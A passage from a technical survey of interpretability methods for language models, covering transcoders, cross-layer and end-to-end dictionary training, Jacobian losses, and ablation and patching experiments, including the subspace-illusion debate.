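which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Here it is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, but one can multiply both by a random vector v and compare the results. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared difference is the same penalty.

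In the toy model, this removed the feature for p almost completely, although the features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated. The method has weaknesses that could matter more in real networks:

- A transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative offsets. These are barely active, so they cost little under the activity penalty, but they have large derivatives that can make the Jacobians match artificially. A penalty that depends more on the number of active features than on their strength helps.
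- A perfect match may be undesirable if the network uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects one large component of the Jacobian to belong to that feature and nine small ones to be side effects.
- The Jacobian at one input doesn't determine the individual features. It is a sum of products of input and output directions, and many different sets of directions give the same sum. The extra information comes from how the sum changes as neurons switch on and off across inputs.

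Olah presents the note as preliminary and the penalty as one promising direction, not a finished solution.

### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

Researchers often want to trace a computation through many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders for this. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

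ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ z₁ + D₂→₃ z₂ + D₃→₃ z₃,

where z₁ now stands for all the feature activations in layer 1, and D₁→₃ contains their output directions for layer 3.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, since the researchers chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they also copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and add back the reconstruction errors. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

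Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared how the two models respond to changes in their activations. One layer after a change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They conclude that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism, and that researchers have to check the mechanism afterwards. Barez and colleagues add that most of the evidence on fidelity comes from small models and short texts similar to the training data.

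The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. This is a useful simplification if the intervening layers only amplify the same feature. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the language model does this too, the cross-layer version misses that interaction.

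### A circuit with a missing step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network with a known circuit. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

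g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If we change d to 1, g and i become 0, so the second layer depends on the results of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder can avoid this dependence with a feature such as

s = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3),

which is 1 on the first of these inputs and 0 on the other 15. This feature can set e, g and i all at once. When the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with enough sparsity pressure, it learned one such feature for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Four more features detected when one of the XORs was false. It reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. In the actual network, cutting the connection between the layers stops the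 second layer from computing i. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second layer correctly used e, f, g and h.

The training loss favours this shortcut because it penalises active features, and writing to extra layers adds little to an active feature's penalty. In the design of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total of 2. With many layers, the difference is much larger.

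The shortcut can also make wrong predictions on new inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network has e = 2 and therefore i = 1, but s and the three similar features are all 0. The researchers argue that a circuit can be unfaithful even if all its predictions are correct, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still use different steps. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem or looks up the answer.

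Another objection is that a lookup table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. With realistic text, the transcoder might need so many special cases that learning the real intermediate steps would be easier. The researchers accept this limitation, so they also looked for signs of the problem in language models.

In GPT-2 small, they trained both kinds of transcoder with about 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder placed nearly all of the attribution to the model's prediction in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily. This would be expected if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they correctly merge features that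 persist across layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to the Gemma result.

One case study examined how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped Gemma make this prediction. These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation, which suggests that it missed a general step. Because the true circuit is unknown, though, the researchers could not rule out that Gemma really does rely on memorisation here and that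 the per-layer transcoders added a false step.

They suggest penalising the output directions for each layer separately, or letting a feature write to only the next few layers. Someone who tried the separate penalties on Qwen 3 models reported that the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

### Stable transcoder features often match neurons

Another test for ordinary transcoders is to compare runs with different seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and called a feature stable if its input and output directions each had a similarity above 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other run. They then used the same threshold to compare features with the layer's own neurons. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, they counted each of the layer's 10,240 neurons as two possible features with opposite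 output directions, for a total of 20,480.

| Dictionary size | Stable features | Stable features that match a neuron | Share of stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

At every dictionary size except the largest, most stable features were approximate copies of neurons that researchers could have read directly from the weights. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of stable features. In the largest dictionary, about 98% of the features had no close counterpart in the other run.

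The table also favors transcoders in one respect, because the number of stable features that don't match a neuron rose from 2,200 to 11,500, which accounts for most of the overall increase. The result depends on the design. With JumpReLU and 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable, while only 13,000 matched neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what the other stable features represent.

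Some of the instability comes from incomplete training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the features that didn't match neurons still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, so they would differ between seeds. The features that matched neurons had moved almost completely away from where they started.

The starting point can also determine what kind of dictionary training produces. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's input directions near those of neurons, 92% of the directions ended with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Both transcoders reached the same loss, so very different dictionaries can meet the objective equally well for the same layer, and a researcher needs another basis for choosing between them.

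For the same layer, a public transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. Keeping only the features that matched neurons gave about the same similarity, while keeping only the others gave about 0.05. This suggests that the other features explain little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input, though the comparison does not cover larger interventions.

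### Are the neurons a better answer?

Using neurons as units doesn't require choosing a seed, a dictionary size or a training text, and together they reproduce the layer's output exactly. The nonlinearity also makes them a privileged basis, unlike the axes of the residual stream. The usual complaint is that too many neurons are active and that each responds to unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski reduce both problems by keeping only the strongest activations, typically 32 to 128 per token. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

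Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders made better replacement models than neurons with their weaker activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of the transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, so some of what the transcoders captured may have little effect on predictions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the linear map's training penalized KL divergence, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only on the layer's output.

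Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. In one case study, Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and ablating their contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Neurons do worse than transcoder features on very specific concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers selected the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase in Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with 0% for neurons. This doesn't show that the network has a variable for each phrase. The result also varied greatly between transcoders, and was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B.

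Neurons also become harder to interpret beyond their highest activations. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons were active in one layer. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder had features specifically for "red". Their output directions were approximately weighted sums of a few neurons' output directions. For example, one feature's direction was roughly 0.68 times the first neuron's plus 0.38 times the second's, with small contributions from two other neurons.

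The Sparse Transformer shows how such mixtures could arise. Korznikov and colleagues compressed its middle MLP into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons. Each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones, many of them unrelated. The compressed network's neurons are real steps in its calculation, but the original features might describe what it does more simply.

Later layers may also use only a combination of neurons, as in the earlier network that approximated x². A transcoder that perfectly copied that network's ten ReLU neurons would be faithful to the layer but would not identify the weighted sum that the network uses. To find such a variable, a researcher has to look at how later layers use the layer's output.

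## Does training on the network's final output identify the features?

A transcoder takes account of one layer, but a network's internal variables depend on what all the later layers do. Researchers can include those layers by training a dictionary on the network's final output. The usual check on an SAE, which replaces h with ĥ and compares the new output probabilities p̂ with the original ones p, becomes part of the training loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call this end-to-end training. Their loss is

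KL(p, p̂) + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

which keeps the activity penalty of an ordinary SAE but replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence.

Braun and colleagues worried that ĥ might produce the right output by an unusual route, for example by using a step in a later layer that normally serves another purpose, so they trained a second version that also penalises the squared error in the activations of every later layer. Neither version penalises the error at the SAE's own layer.

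### Fewer features for the same output

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues chose them because they increased the network's cross-entropy by similar amounts. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the network gives to the actual next token, and it was 3.139 without an SAE. A feature counts as in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

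| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's increase. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

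The end-to-end dictionaries also seemed to have less feature splitting. The ordinary SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the end-to-end version that matches later layers had features for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The network's predictions apparently depend little on some of the distinctions that an ordinary SAE represents with separate features.

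### What the loss constrains

Let e = ĥ − h be the reconstruction error. When e is small, the KL divergence has a simple form:

1. The later layers turn e into a change in the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. This change is approximately Je, where J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every entry of h.
2. The divergence is zero at e = 0 and never negative, so e = 0 is a minimum and there is no term proportional to e.
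3. The first remaining term is ½(Je)ᵀF(Je), where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability.

Altogether,

KL(p, p̂) ≈ ½ eᵀ(JᵀFJ)e.

*FishBack* (2026) states this as a theorem, and *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows that the remainder shrinks with the cube of the error. The formula needs only the first derivatives of the later layers because, according to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the second derivatives are multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero at the minimum.

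An ordinary SAE minimises eᵀe, which treats errors in all directions equally. The end-to-end loss instead weights each error by its effect on the output. For a network with a yes-or-no output, *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the weighting matrix as p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is the probability of "yes" and g is the gradient of the logit. Suppose the logit is 3h₁ + h₂, so that g = (3, 1), and p is 0.9. Two possible errors then compare as follows:

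| Error e | Squared length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | about 0.004 |
| (0.1, −0.3) | 0.10 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's training loss is lower for the first error, while an end-to-end SAE's is lower for the second, which leaves the logit unchanged. Sparsity does not necessarily resolve this difference. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different quantities.

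This weighting helps with the network that approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. Its later layers use only the weighted sum of the neurons, with weights w = (1, 2, …, 2). If we train an SAE to match that sum, a feature with direction d and activity c contributes c(w·d). Since d has length 1, the contribution per unit of activity is largest when d points along w. The activity penalty therefore favours the direction that the network uses.

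A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so the loss penalises errors in many more directions. Some directions still have very little effect on the output. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues examined the direction in which the activations varied most. They replaced the activation's component along this direction with one from another text, at every token except the first. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 PCA directions. The ordinary SAE reproduced the component well, and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction. The SAE trained to match the output and later layers had only two features in that cluster, and reproduced the component poorly after the first token.

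*Shaped SAEs* (2026) separates such directions before training. For Gemma-2-2B, it averages a Jacobian of the later layers over 1,000 prompts and uses the average to divide the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions into 1,536 "live" and 768 "quiet" ones.

### Are the features more important to the network?

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether end-to-end features affect the output more strongly than ordinary ones. They added feature directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured the resulting KL divergence in the output. They used features that were inactive in the text, and compared SAEs with an L0 of about 30. Features trained only on the output had the least effect. Features trained to match later layers as well had less effect than ordinary features when the added vector was short, but the difference shrank as the vector got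 longer.

Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features have weaker effects because they are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the network is insensitive to. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since an end-to-end SAE explains more of the network's performance at a given L0. In addition, the end-to-end loss trains features to jointly produce the right output on real text, so it does not require each feature to have a large effect when it is added where it was inactive.

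The same experiments suggest that end-to-end reconstructions can be far from the original activation without changing the output much. When Lee and Heimersheim moved an activation towards and then past its end-to-end reconstruction, the divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

An end-to-end SAE can also get the length of the activation wrong with little effect on the output it is trained to match, because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each layer uses it. At layer 10, reconstructions trained only on the output averaged 15% of the original length at positions after the first token, compared with 91% for the ordinary SAE. Training pushes towards shorter reconstructions because they reduce the activity penalty. But later layers add their outputs to the stream at roughly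 the usual scale, so the reconstruction makes up a smaller share of the sum than the original activation did.

### Why combined features still win

The KL divergence depends on the dictionary only through the reconstruction ĥ, so two dictionaries with the same reconstructions have the same divergence on every input, however large the errors are. The activity penalty then determines which one training favors.

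In the coloured-shapes example, the separate and combined dictionaries both reconstruct every activation exactly, so both have zero divergence. The combined one has lower activity (1.41 against 2), so end-to-end training selects "blue square", as ordinary training does. This happens even for network A, whose later layers use colour and shape separately. Matching later layers doesn't help, because an exact reconstruction at one layer gives exact activations at all later ones. The losses would be the same for network B, which does use the combinations.

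The result changes if the network's output depends only on colour. A dictionary with only blue and red features then gives the right output with an activity of 1, lower than the 1.41 of the combined features. End-to-end training can therefore discard a variable that later layers ignore, but it doesn't determine how to divide up the information they use.

### A short fine-tune

Training ordinary SAEs may already do much of what the end-to-end loss is meant to do. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), larger dictionaries with the same L0 had lower reconstruction error and lower KL divergence, and the two followed a power law.

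*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original network and the network with the SAE inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, this method did at least as well as training on both terms throughout when k was 40, 80 or 160, but did worse when k was 20.

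Much of the gain seems to come from a simple correction. Karvonen got more than half of it with rank-2 changes to the SAE's weights, each of which could act along only two directions. Small linear corrections after the SAE gave about 60% of the gain, but added little when combined with fine-tuning. Lower cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that training has found better features, since largely the same features with a small correction can achieve it.

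On the benchmark SAEBench, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at detecting labelled concepts with single features and at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs showed smaller changes, including an improvement in removing the misleading correlation and a decline in separating attributes.

Karvonen trained some SAEs with both terms from the start. Their cross-entropy was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, but they scored notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption. Karvonen suggests that the two sets of SAEs may have learned fundamentally different features. The tests may also give higher scores to features people find convenient than to the network's own variables, which may be more entangled. The order of the training data is another possible cause, because end-to-end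 training processes whole texts and so cannot shuffle individual activations.

In another of Karvonen's experiments, fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss as fine-tuning on both KL divergence and reconstruction error, but the reconstruction error was significantly worse. Matching the network's output therefore doesn't ensure that its activations are reconstructed accurately.

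### End-to-end transcoders

Researchers can also train transcoders on the final output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, replacing all four MLPs at once and minimising the KL divergence from the original output.

When transcoders replace every MLP, each one can receive either the residual stream from the original model (clean-input mode) or the stream that earlier transcoders have already changed (error-propagating mode). A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would work equally well in both modes. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders, which is smallest when training and testing use the same mode.

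| Training mode | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Propagating errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learn a "compensatory strategy". In error-propagating mode, for instance, a transcoder learns both to imitate its own MLP and to correct the errors of earlier transcoders. These corrections lower the loss, but they cannot be part of the original network's computation, because the original network has no transcoder errors to correct.

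The researchers also trained transcoders one layer at a time, still using the final output, so the transcoders could not learn to correct one another. Inserting each one individually increased the cross-entropy by only 0.13–0.19, while inserting all four together increased it by 0.56–0.99. Training one layer at a time removes much of the compensation, but errors still accumulate when the transcoders are used together.

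This problem differs from the coloured-shapes one, where both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly. Here the output on training inputs is approximately right, but the individual transcoder layers compute something different from the original layers. A test in another mode reveals this mismatch, but it would not distinguish a single "blue square" feature from separate "blue" and "square" features.

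### Training for causal effects

Another approach is to reward an SAE when changes to its features have sensible effects. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, studied small transformers trained on artificial languages with known rules, one of which was a simple fragment of English. Ordinary SAEs found features for the fragment's parts of speech, including one active only on adjectives. But setting this feature to values between minus and plus its maximum had essentially no visible effect on the generated text.

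Menon and colleagues added a loss based on pairs of tokens from the same sequence. If their codes are l₁ and l₂, and g converts a code into the network's logits, the causal loss is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂),

where λ is now a random number between 0 and 1. A partial change in the code should therefore produce a corresponding partial change in the output. Each token's partner is the one with the most similar code, which keeps the changes small.

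With this loss, changing the adjective feature shifted the parts of speech in the generated text as expected, given that only nouns can follow adjectives in this language. Once the shift became large, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply.

The causal loss has a strong bias of its own, because it trains g to behave like a linear function. Menon and colleagues found causal features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors are the same wherever they occur. A noun's possible successors depend on whether it is the subject or the object, which the network has to compute through attention, a much less linear process. Training with the loss also failed to find features for the two other languages, matched brackets and arithmetic expressions, which rely more on attention. A variable with the kind of nonlinear effect that this loss discourages can still be important to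 the network.

The loss also does little to distinguish separate features for blue and square from a combined feature for "blue square". A standard decoder turns a mixture of two codes into the same mixture of their reconstructions, so two dictionaries with identical reconstructions have identical causal losses for any given pair of tokens. Their losses can differ only if they pair tokens differently, which is possible because the pairing depends on the codes.

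*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses the later layers differently, by putting gradient information into the SAE's activation function. It reports that this explains more of the output at a given dictionary size and sparsity, and that the features are better at steering that output.

### Training for sparse connections

The number of connections between features does distinguish network A from network B, at least when the neurons of the next layer are fixed. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, build a preference for few connections into training. They train one SAE on an MLP's input x and another on its output y, and minimise

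MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|.

MSE is the mean squared error, and Jᵢⱼ is now the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. This penalty pushes the derivatives towards zero so that each output feature depends on few input features, whereas Jacobian matching makes a transcoder respond like the MLP. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only k features are active on each side, and with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero, so training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

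On several Pythia models, the connections became much sparser, reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the features were about as interpretable as before. A derivative measures only the effect of a small change, but Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one by reducing an input feature's strength by 1, compared with a median strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the effect almost exactly.

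They also compared trained networks with versions with random weights. The connections were sparser in the trained networks, and the Jacobian penalty increased sparsity more in the trained networks than in the random ones. This is better evidence of learned structure than description scores, which Heap and colleagues found to be similar for trained and random networks.

In the coloured-shapes example, however, both ends of a connection can now change. Suppose network A's next layer passes on colour and shape separately. If both SAEs have separate colour and shape features, each input feature connects to its counterpart in the output, giving four connections. If both have combined features, such as "blue square", each again connects to its counterpart, and the four objects also require four connections. If one SAE has combined features and the other has separate ones, eight connections are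 needed. Preferring few connections therefore favours dictionaries that use the same kind of feature, but it does not determine which kind.

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues cite Jacobian SAEs as practical support for preferring few dependencies. Their theory can separate groups of factors, and it can also identify every factor individually if the pattern of connections between factors and observations is diverse enough. The connections don't have to be sparse, but each factor must be singled out by some comparison of the observed variables. The derivatives must also vary enough across inputs, and the density of the factors must be positive everywhere.

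These conditions do not fit a Jacobian SAE well. In the theorem, one end of each connection is an observed variable that the learner cannot redefine, while a Jacobian SAE learns both ends. The theorem also assumes a smooth, injective generating process, which rules out superposition, where there are more factors than observed dimensions. Finally, it requires the factors to have positive density everywhere, which a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have.

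### Agreement across seeds

Training on the output alone seems to make the learned features less consistent between runs. Braun and colleagues found that two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar features, as did two SAEs that were also trained to match later layers. But two SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different features. The researchers infer that many sets of features can produce the same output distribution by different paths.

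Bushnaq and colleagues found the same tendency in transcoders. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest counterpart in the other run.

| | Trained on MLP outputs | Trained on the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The end-to-end loss adds some constraints but removes others. A dictionary no longer has to reproduce directions that hardly affect the output, and transcoders can divide the computation among layers in different ways, so different random starting points can lead to different solutions. Matching later layers as well restores some of the constraints, which may explain why SAEs trained this way agreed better. The lower agreement without this matching could also mean that end-to-end training is harder to optimise, since the comparison does not show that every run reached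 the best possible loss.

None of these experiments shows that an end-to-end, causal or Jacobian loss makes runs agree more than ordinary training does. Menon and colleagues and Farnik and colleagues do not compare features across seeds in their main experiments. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a significant increase in agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but its method aligns the encoder with the decoder and does not use the later layers.

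## Does a causal effect show that a feature is the network's own variable?

The transcoder and end-to-end losses evaluate a dictionary by the combined result of all its features. A researcher can also change one feature, run the remaining layers and see how the output changes. Changing one of the network's own variables should change the output for at least some inputs, but changing a feature that isn't one of them can also change the output.

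### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

The main experiments differ in the value they give to the feature. Zero ablation sets its strength to 0, which removes its contribution from the activation. Mean ablation uses the feature's average strength, and resampling uses its strength on some other input. In activation patching, the researcher chooses that other input deliberately. For example, a researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", record part of its activations, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably carries information about where landmarks are. Steering sets the feature to a value the researcher chooses, often far above its usual range.

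Each of these experiments needs a separate run for every feature, which is slow with tens of thousands of features. Gradients provide a cheaper estimate. If y is the output of interest and the code changes from c to c′, the first-order approximation is

y(c) − y(c′) ≈ (c₁ − c′₁) ∂y/∂c₁ + … + (cₙ − c′ₙ) ∂y/∂cₙ.

Removing only feature i leaves one term, cᵢ ∂y/∂cᵢ, which is the feature's attribution. A single backward pass gives the attributions of all features. The attribution is an exact estimate of the effect of ablation if y is linear in c, but it can be poor otherwise. If y = ReLU(c − 1) and c = 3, the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3, while ablation lowers y by 2, from 2 to 0.

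### Effects in the wrong coordinates

Suppose that h = (1, 0) and that the network computes y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), so its variables are the two coordinates. Removing h₁ lowers y from 1 to 0, and removing h₂ has no effect. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees splits h into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Removing the first part leaves (0.5, −0.5) and lowers y to 0.5, while removing the second leaves (0.5, 0.5) and keeps y at 1. The table also shows the same removals for a linear network.

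| Network | Axes | Effect of removing the first part | Effect of removing the second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) | Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) | Rotated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h₁ + h₂ | Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ | Rotated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first rotated direction has a clear effect in both networks, so an effect alone is weak evidence that a feature is the network's own variable. Additivity is more informative. Removing the whole activation changes y by 1. In the ReLU network, after a rotation by θ, the effects of removing each direction separately sum to 1 − |sin θ cos θ|. This equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the directions lie along the original axes. In the linear network, the effects sum to 1 for every rotation.

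Whether a feature passes also depends on the input. At h = (1, 1), the rotated axes pass even in the ReLU network, because the whole activation lies along one of them and removing it produces the entire effect. "Blue square" likewise passes on a familiar object, even in network A, whose own variables are blue and square, because it is the only active feature and so accounts for the entire effect.

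Additivity can also fail for genuine variables. If y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and both inputs are 1, removing either one lowers y from 1 to 0. The separate effects sum to 2, but removing both lowers y by only 1. This is how a network would compute AND, and its two inputs are reasonable variables.

Gradient attributions cannot be used for this test because their sum, the dot product of h with the gradient, is the same in every coordinate system. In the ReLU example, taking the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, the attributions are 1 and 0 on the original axes and 0.5 and 0.5 on the rotated ones, so both pairs sum to 1.

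### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also work by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They study patching along a single direction v of length 1, which replaces h with

h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Suppose we patch the hidden activations from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

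1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their components along v are 3.54 and 0.71, a difference of 2.83.
3. Adding 2.83v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch transfers the number perfectly, although the network normally carries it through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input. Because v combines the two, patching along v uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which changes the output.

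Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real network, GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave something to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the signal. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect.

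They tried this in the residual stream and in an MLP that earlier work had not linked to the signal. In the table, the "connected part" is a direction minus the component that has no effect on the next weights' output. The middle column shows the percentage by which the right name's logit lead over the wrong name shrinks. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers reversed |
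|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the residual stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output weights ignore, as in the toy network. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect when the ignored part was removed, which suggests that the model really uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. It therefore has many directions that its output weights ignore,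 and others that can write almost anything to the stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the term "illusion". GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they see a patch that reverses 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The logit measure makes the patch look more effective than it is, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone but the answer is the same. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction could simply have learned to return one answer.

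The reply also shows that the test can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the obvious correct direction is the third unit, v = (0, 0, 1). Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so it looks better than the correct one. If we first rescale the connected parts to length 1, the test can't distinguish the two directions. Both give 5, because the output depends on only one direction and the patch sets the value along it.

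Wu and colleagues conclude that these cases are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. This conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to predict or control the network's behavior under patching. But the toy network's second unit is 0 on every input, so it plays no part in the normal computation, however well the patch works. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no parallel route can bypass the patch, and checking the steps between the patch and the output.

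### Does steering a feature change only one concept?

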